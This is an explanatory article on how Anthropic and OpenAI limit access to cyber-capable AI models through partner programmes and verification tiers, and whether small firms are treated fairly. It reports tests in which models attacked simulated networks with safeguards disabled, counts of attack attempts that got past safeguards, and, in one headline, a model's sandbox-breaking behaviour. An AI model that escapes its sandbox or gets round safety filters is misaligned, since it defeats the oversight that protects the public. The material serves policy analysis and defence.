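# Trusted-partner access to dual-use AI: how partners are selected and whether small firms are treated fairly

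## What trusted-partner access is and what fairness means here

Trusted-partner access means giving a powerful AI model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to partners, which are organisations or people selected or vetted in advance. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The ordinary alternative is general release, in which the developer offers the model to any paying customer or to the public, usually with safeguards on.

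The practice became prominent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of mostly large organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Its competitor OpenAI runs its own programme, and the US government has since become involved. Supporters want defenders to fix widely used software before attackers have similarly capable tools. Small firms, volunteer programmers and independent engineers respond that they also have software to defend.

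### Why one model can both repair and break software

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, a program might reserve room for a twenty-character name but never check the name's length. Someone who sends a longer one can overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with enough skill, make the machine run their own instructions. To find the flaw, a person or a model has to read the code, notice the missing check, and send a long name to confirm that the program misbehaves. Maintainers and attackers both find it this way, but a maintainer then adds a line that rejects long names, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers don't know about it.

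An ability that serves both defence and attack in this way is a dual-use capability. A filter that checks only the request can do little to tell defenders from attackers, because either might reasonably type "find the flaws in this code and show that they are real". Developers therefore also consider who the user is.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. People who are slow to install updates now have less time to do so before attackers can exploit the flaw.

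The strongest models now go well beyond finding single flaws. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched the safeguards off, no human defenders were on watch, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended.

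### Three ways of limiting access

The bluntest method is to withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Anthropic said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Until then, outsiders could not use the model even for harmless work.

Anthropic has since moved to releasing a model with safeguards and lifting them for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable is available to everyone, while organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Fable's filters block penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weak points) and the writing of exploits, and the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug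 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without passing verification inside Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product.

The remaining method is the identity check, in which a developer sets a model's limits according to what it knows about the user. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September 2026 although the model had reached the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber risk. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted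 access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

In practice the methods overlap, because a developer has to vet users before lifting safeguards for them. But they restrict outsiders to quite different degrees. Withholding a model denies outsiders all of it, safeguards deny them part of it, and an identity check denies nothing to those who can pass. Passing is probably easier for a company with a compliance department than for a volunteer with a personal email address.

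### The argument for a head start

A head start is the time in which partners can find and repair flaws before similar capability is widely available. The general case for one runs:

1. Attackers will have the capability soon, whatever any single developer does.
2. Defenders who get it first can repair more before that happens.
3. Each added partner adds some risk that someone will misuse the capability or let it leak.
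4. So a developer should give it early, to few, and first to those whose repairs protect the most people.

The best supported of these claims is that attackers will catch up soon. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot control who uses them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts these models four to six months behind the strongest ones and expects them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. A lag of that length, counted from GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, would end between January and March. Other estimates are longer. In the essay *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon give about eight months, and AISI measured six to ten in 2025. AISI has also warned that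 a narrowing gap does not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. States might instead catch up by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs.

An old precedent is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse and released smaller versions first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains the pauses between releases as time to study risks and benefits.

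According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model before its release, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated it. OpenAI's study had found no malicious use of the versions already released. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after larger models had appeared elsewhere, to give later developers what it called "a test case of a full staged release process". The case supports the claim that capability spreads quickly, but it is less informative about partners because, apart from some university research, the stages were the same for everybody.

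The claim about repair is shakier. Ee and Kraprayoon borrow the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability, and they think this buffer is worth having. But they note that AI currently speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Developers have to test a patch before shipping it (a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024), and customers then have to install it. A partner without the staff for this work gets a long list of unfixed flaws, which is a reasonable argument for starting with large organisations.

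Repairs made by large organisations can also protect many other firms. When the maker of an operating system repairs it, every firm that runs it benefits, including firms unaware of the programme. But the repair doesn't fix a firm's own code, its settings or the products of its smaller suppliers. Much of the dispute over fairness therefore depends on an empirical question, which is how much of a small firm's exposure lies in software that partners maintain.

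Each partner adds risk because it brings more accounts for thieves to steal and more employees who might abuse them. The amount varies, and a lone researcher whose every session the developer logs may well add less risk than a corporation with fifty thousand staff. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, sets out the best case for restriction and then argues that it does not hold for security teams who need the same capabilities for defence. Aisle is a vendor with an interest in the answer, though the point does not depend on that.

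The premises are also in tension. If attackers will have the capability by spring, defenders lose only the remaining months of their head start when a partner leaks it, and that loss shrinks every week. The argument therefore supports a restriction that loosens over time, not a permanently closed list, and it doesn't cover who should draw up the list.

### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon had worked on the idea before any of these programmes existed. In a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer has three options, which shade into one another as the model grows more capable:

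- Promote access: spread the capability widely, through open release or active help with adoption. This suits lower-risk models.
- Manage access: sort users into tiers, with checks and controls to match. This suits the middle of the range.
- Deny by default: admit only a few defenders, under close monitoring. This is for capabilities that could, for instance, give a criminal gang the powers of a state.

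To place a model on this range, the institute suggests a scale from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's rating is its highest score in any area. Defenders are rated on criticality, which is how much depends on them, and maturity, which is how securely they work and how readily they could use the tool. Those who score high on both, such as Apple or Microsoft, are called "keystone defenders". They come first, together with critical but ill-equipped organizations such as many operators of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would harm many people (power, water, hospitals, payments and widely used software). Independent security researchers come next because their work protects others.

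An ordinary small business scores low on both measures, so the design places it in the bottom tier. The institute acknowledged that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and even invite lawsuits. One of its proposals would reduce the disadvantage to small firms. A developer or government could keep a dangerous model to itself, use it to test other organisations' defences, and give them the findings.

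Ee and Kraprayoon, the institute's two authors, have since complained that developers took up only half of the idea, restricting access to keep a capability from attackers. The other half is promoting access, which means choosing which defenders to help, building tools they can run, and sending people to install them. They think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for that.

### Four complaints

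Critics of partner programmes use "unfair" to mean at least four things. The remedies differ, so it helps to consider each complaint separately.

The protection complaint is that small firms stay exposed while large ones repair their systems. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often hold sensitive data and spend too little on security, and they have got by partly because skilled human attackers were scarce. With cheap AI attacks, they can no longer rely on that scarcity. Haigh considers it "perhaps likely" that the newest models, working without human help, could already breach some British companies with typical defences. The usual reply is that access alone would do little for a water utility with nobody to run the model, and that such bodies need finished tools, prompt patches and visiting engineers. That is a good answer for the utility but a poor one for a five-person software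 company that has the skill and lacks only the access.

A firm can be safe and still have a complaint about competition if its rivals are partners and it is not. Suppose two security companies bid for the same audit and only one is a partner. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, Help Net Security reports. These figures come from the seller, and they may understate the gap, because when Fable blocks an outsider's request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Even a few months can be long enough for the outsider to lose a customer, though defenders of the programmes can say the advantage is a temporary by-product of choosing partners for their reach. Admitting direct rivals at the same time would help, as would limiting partners to using the model on their own code.

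The complaint about procedure is that the criteria are hidden and nobody hears appeals. It can be justified even if every selection was correct. Rejected applicants who don't know the standard can't tell whether to improve their security, send a missing document or give up, and without appeals, mistakes go uncorrected. Developers can answer that detailed criteria would help impostors pass and that appeals would use up part of a window that lasts only months. The point about impostors has some force, but it is a better reason to hide detection methods than to hide the standard itself. Banks, for example, tell customers which documents to bring without explaining how they detect forgeries.

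Authority is about who has the right to choose partners. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that developers design their programmes without full sight of the threats, which governments know partly from classified intelligence, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure appear less involved than technology firms. An article in War on the Rocks calls on the US administration to decide who gets full-strength cyber tools, with verified and logged access for qualified defenders. But a developer knows its model best and can act within days, and a government has its own favourites and secrets. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government applies the label "covered frontier model" to a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Letting officials choose might resolve the complaint about authority but worsen the one about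 procedure.

### Six questions for any programme

The answers to six questions show which of these complaints a given programme has earned:

1. Who chooses the partners: the developer, a government, or some body between them?
2. By what criterion do they choose? Reach, security record, ability to pay and prior acquaintance can all produce similar-looking lists.
3. Have they published the criterion?
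4. Can an outsider apply, or does admission come only by invitation?
5. On what terms do partners get access? Price, permitted uses, monitoring and any duty to share findings all belong here.
6. When does access widen? A date, a stated condition and a promise are very different things. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* contained a promise of a broader programme "soon", while a company representative told Axios that there was no clear timeline.

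## Project Glasswing: Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The programme gave organisations chosen by Anthropic access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) before others had a comparable model. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven are seven general technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), a bank (JPMorganChase) and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects.

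Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model, but did not name them. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, so their head start probably began in March.

### Credits, price and donations

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. An even split among some 50 members would come to about $2 million each, though Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how it divided the credits. After the preview, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each a little shorter than an average English word. A scan that read 40 million tokens of code and wrote 2 million tokens of analysis would therefore cost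 $1,250. That is a trivial sum for Cisco, but not for a volunteer who wanted to repeat the scan before every release.

Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security. It gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which help projects find and fix flaws, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used projects. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, but the announcement included no similar scheme for companies.

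In return, partners were to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

### What the partners found

The first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out after six weeks. By then, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which routes and protects web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches in its latest release.

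While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is probably the most persuasive result for a small firm outside the programme, because its staff get the fixes just by updating their browser.

Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the partner figure comes from a survey of only some members, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's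 *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that 33 organisations supplied the data. The programme had roughly 200 members, so Anthropic's multiplier is close to what scaling the results in proportion to membership would give. That scaling assumes that members who didn't respond found about as much as those who did. They may well have found less, since partners with impressive results have more reason to respond.

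Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 or 15 flaws. One patch can close several flaws, so partners have probably repaired a larger share than that ratio suggests, but most of the 135,000 flaws may still have been open in October.

The security vendor VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 7,349 are public and 217 are marked as fixed. Of the public findings, 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and maintainers had yet to fix 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

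Readers can learn little about the partners from these numbers, however. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly patches. VulnCheck's count is therefore good evidence that volunteers can't keep up, but poor evidence that the programme as a whole has failed. Outsiders have no independent count of the partners' repairs, so the case that the head start worked rests mostly on a survey that Anthropic ran.

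When Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, it wrote that partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The new effort includes free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. This partly addresses Ee and Kraprayoon's complaint that developers had restricted access without actively helping anyone to use it.

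### Whose code counts

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) contains the clearest statement of how it chooses partners. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's codebase "could be catastrophic", and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

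Anthropic's figure measures how far an organisation's code reaches, which can be very different from the organisation's size. For example, a regional bank with 900 employees and 400,000 customers might write its own mobile app. If attackers took over the app, customers could lose their savings and the bank might collapse, but the number of people directly affected would be 0.4% of Anthropic's figure.

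Two unpaid volunteers with no staff might maintain a small library (ready-made code that other programs include) for reading image files. If the makers of phones, browsers and hospital record systems have all built it into their products, two billion people could be running it without knowing it exists. By Anthropic's measure, the volunteers should get the model long before the bank does.

This is a sensible way to start for a developer that can admit only a few hundred members, since fixing the library also protects the bank's customers. But the measure assesses each organisation separately. A thousand regional banks with similar home-made apps would together serve 400 million people, yet none of them would qualify, even though a criminal who had automated the attack on one could move on to the next with little extra effort.

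Most of the launch partners fit the criterion easily. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most of the world's phones and personal computers, and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed that its code runs on a large number of machines. JPMorganChase is a less obvious fit because other companies don't build their products on its software, though a successful attack on it could spread through the financial system.

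Less is known about the June group. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* relays reports that it includes Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity. Okta fits the criterion well, since thousands of other companies use its log-in service. NATO and the EU agency are not known for software that 100 million people run. If the reports are right, Anthropic must have considered something besides the reach of a codebase when it chose them, perhaps national security, which its post also mentions. The word "most" in the estimate allows for such exceptions.

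Besides having enough reach, each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The June post doesn't specify these requirements, but they were probably similar to the controls Anthropic now lists for its highest access tier, which include single sign-on, background checks, company-controlled devices with malware protection, and limits on outgoing network traffic. These are reasonable demands, since a partner's account would be an attractive target for thieves. Most large companies already meet them, but the two volunteers working in the evenings on their own laptops almost certainly don't. So a criterion that ignores size can still produce a list of mostly large organisations.

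### What outsiders could find out

By June, outsiders could learn the names of the twelve launch partners, the programme's approximate size, the industries it covered, the price and the general criterion for selection. Anthropic had not published a full list of members, its security requirements, or a way for companies to apply or contest being left out. It also had not said how many organisations met the criterion but were not admitted.

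As early as April, a reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog asked whether a complete list of members existed, and wondered whether membership might affect a software company's customers, share price or insurance fees. This is the simplest complaint about competition, that if buyers treat membership as a mark of quality, a firm may lose business merely because it isn't a member.

Publishing the list would tell attackers whose accounts to go after, which is a reason to keep it private. That reason is stronger for small members than for large ones, because the launch announcement had already named some of the most attractive targets. It doesn't justify withholding the security requirements.

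The security company Zafran (2026) said on 3 June that it was getting early access to "Mythos-class capabilities" outside the announced groups, through the Cyber Verification Program, a separate scheme for security professionals. In August, Anthropic said this scheme covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos-class access still to come. Zafran may have been a trial case, or its marketing may have overstated its access. Either way, a competitor reading both statements couldn't have worked out how to get the same access.

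### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

In April Anthropic made any wider release of Mythos-class models conditional on better safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, 63 days after Glasswing began, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer limits, to partners.

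The two statements can be reconciled, although the change looks abrupt. Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, because they kept the public from dangerous uses by blocking all dual-use security work, including legitimate work. Small firms gained a much better general model in June but very little extra help with testing their defences. Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models following a US export-control directive. When Mythos 5 returned, it went to a set of US organisations.

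In August Anthropic tried a different way of reaching more defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access to the model carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only finished output, such as a suggested patch, can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning tool for business customers, and began working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Users of these products see patches or alerts but cannot ask the model for an exploit.

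This suits a hospital without specialists better than a small security company that wants to build such a product and now has to compete with Anthropic's established partners. The August post did invite builders of security tools to register their interest, and it announced a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their code.

Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1, and in November Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% below the original. The scan that would have cost $1,250 in April now costs $400. Latecomers missed the months when Anthropic's credits covered much of the bill, but they pay far less for a more capable model.

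### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program began in the spring as a way for vetted security professionals to use Anthropic's public models with fewer blocks. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with Glasswing. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the merger, included an application link for customers, so six months after the launch ordinary companies and individuals could finally ask for a Mythos model.

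There are three tiers. The current terms are in a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised attacks on systems and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
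| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

The lowest tier has fairly light requirements. An individual needs a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID, a description of their security work and, in some cases, a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replace their access keys every seven days. From 15 December, long-lived keys will no longer be accepted. The two volunteers with the image library could probably do all this in an evening or two.

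Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-step attacks, with five attempts at each, Help Net Security reports. Without verification, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The test was of offensive work, which Defense Access isn't supposed to allow, so four successes in 50 attempts don't show that the tier is useless to a maintainer who wants to check a bug report. But anyone whose job is to attack systems with permission needs Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for it.

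Small testing firms can be admitted. The easiest way is to provide one proof in the firm's own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted report. A new firm or a lone consultant without such proof will be rejected. Even after admission, a firm may use the model only for its own security until it obtains separate approval to use it for clients, which is a drawback for firms whose business is testing clients' systems.

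Organisations that apply for Specialized Access now face a harder test than the partners Anthropic chose in April. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and describe what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government then review the application together. According to the page, operating critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself. Existing Glasswing members, however, moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used. Some of them would surely have qualified anyway, but Anthropic chose them for the reach of their code, which doesn't establish that they need the least restricted version of the model.

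The procedure is still much better than it was. The October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic might turn an organisation down if its main business isn't defensive, if Anthropic can't confirm who it is, or if a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can keep any lower tier they qualified for and reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. The help page describes no way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

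### Schneier and Lie's objection

These improvements don't address whether Anthropic should be choosing the partners. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay that Schneier and David Lie wrote for Schneier on Security ten days after the launch, argues that it should not. Schneier and Lie did think it was sensible to give the makers of widely used software the first chance to patch it, and they took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness.

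They argued in part that nobody outside could check the decision. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but hadn't said how often the model raised false alarms in its unfiltered output. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

Schneier and Lie also questioned which software would get attention. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They are likely to do worse on medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. An attacker with expertise in one of those fields could get further with the model than Anthropic's engineers would. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for academic researchers and specialists in such fields,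 because fifty companies, however well chosen, can't replace the knowledge of a whole research community.

Schneier and Lie's main point was that a private company with limited staff and money was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. When it overlooks something in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in those decisions. Schneier and Lie expected regulation eventually. In the meantime, they asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

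Anthropic's post of 2 June comes closest to a reply. In it, Anthropic accepted that the programme was far too small and said that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But wide release required safeguards that didn't exist, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without any safeguards. On this view, a small, imperfect list was better than an open release or waiting several months for a better procedure.

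This is a convincing defence of restricting the model in April. Schneier and Lie don't really dispute it, since they don't ask for wide release. One reader complained that they had ignored the risks of even the broader access they did propose, which would surely grow once professors began sharing the model with their graduate students. But the case for a short list of partners doesn't show that Anthropic should choose them. The essay has a gap here too, because someone had to choose in April, and Schneier and Lie don't name anyone else who could have done it in time.

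Anthropic has met some of the specific demands. It said in a May report that reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious flaws the model reported in open-source code and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The June expansion added utilities and hospital suppliers, and a university engineer who studies control systems can now apply for Defense Access. Schneier criticized the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security. He called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

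That last claim is hard to reconcile with the Firefox results, or with AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. If the claim were true, small firms would also have less to complain about, since they would lose little by being denied a model no better than the ones they can already buy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues the opposite, that access to the best models, like talent, data and infrastructure, now affects which security companies succeed. If so, Anthropic's choice of partners affects its customers' competitors as well as public safety.

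The April announcement suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this kind of work. So far Anthropic has instead brought in the US government, and only for the highest tier, Specialized Access. American voters therefore have some indirect influence over who gets that access. A Portuguese power company that wants to test its own grid with the least restricted model must satisfy both Anthropic and the US government, and the Portuguese who depend on that grid have no vote in either.

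## Trusted Access for Cyber: OpenAI lets defenders apply

OpenAI took applications for access, whereas Anthropic invited organisations it had picked because their code reaches a great many people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, sets out a pilot in which people who proved their identity could use the company's models for security work that the safeguards might otherwise block. However, researchers who wanted the most permissive models could only express interest in a separate programme, which, like Anthropic's, was by invitation.

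### From a pilot to Daybreak

The pilot began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced higher tiers. The highest unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to help with binary reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code).

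Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) compared OpenAI's thousands of users with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. The comparison makes OpenAI's access look slightly broader than it was, because most of those users were getting ordinary models with fewer refusals. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and didn't say how many.

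Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 of the participants, including eight banks and investment firms, among them Goldman Sachs, Citi and BlackRock. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners, so the best-known participants in the two programmes overlapped heavily despite the difference in method. The first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million in credits were instead the security specialists Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI invited other teams with a record of fixing open-source or critical infrastructure software to apply.

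In May, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. It also introduced Daybreak, its family of cybersecurity products, according to The Hacker News (2026). A June version of OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, calls the access programme the "governance model" for Daybreak. OpenAI sells Daybreak to defenders and uses Trusted Access to decide who gets the less restricted parts.

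Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI responded on 10 August with the present tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber with them and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

### What an applicant has to do

An individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is the person signing in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. In outline, OpenAI requires the applicant to register the key and a second secure sign-in method, save a set of recovery codes, and sign in again on every device. Passwords and emailed codes stop working for that account. The applicant then completes an identity check and chooses which key to use for Daybreak. Completing every step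 does not guarantee approval.

These are sensible precautions for an account that can help write exploits, and they are stricter than Anthropic's requirements for individuals. But someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

An administrator must submit the organisation's application through OpenAI's products. The intake form covers the organisation's identity, a contact person, its existing relationship with OpenAI, its professional use and how it expects to benefit. The administrator attests that the answers are accurate and that they have authority to sign, then goes through an individual identity check.

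An organisation that submits the form also accepts a contract addendum. Its staff may use the access only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and it may not share or resell the access without OpenAI's written consent. It must report any suspected misuse at once. Giving false information or failing to report a change in its answers counts as a material breach. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund or impose new conditions "in its sole discretion".

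The indemnity clause matters most to a small firm. If somebody uses the firm's credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the firm pays the damages and OpenAI's legal costs. The liability limits in the ordinary customer contract don't apply. Suppose an employee at a ten-person consultancy mistypes an address range and takes down a hospital's booking system. A bank could absorb the bill or contest it for years, but the same bill might put the consultancy out of business. Only government bodies that the law bars from accepting such a clause are exempt.

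### What each tier unlocks

Approval has no effect until an administrator or the user turns on Daybreak. The effect then depends on the tier and the model, as shown in the table, which is based on OpenAI's help page as of 30 November.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not applicable | Individuals, companies, governments | Companies |
| Intended work | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | Sorting bug reports, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Authorised attacks on systems, advanced vulnerability research |
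| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

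Blue users get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra only inside a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red. A researcher at a Red-approved bank can therefore get fewer refusals from Astra at work but the standard refusals on a personal account verified with the same passport. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had said it was working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers, and so far it has done so only in Red-approved workspaces.

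OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what the lower tier allowed in May, before the tier was given a colour. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a harmless version scanner. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. It still refuses to run the exploit against a live website, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber will go further.

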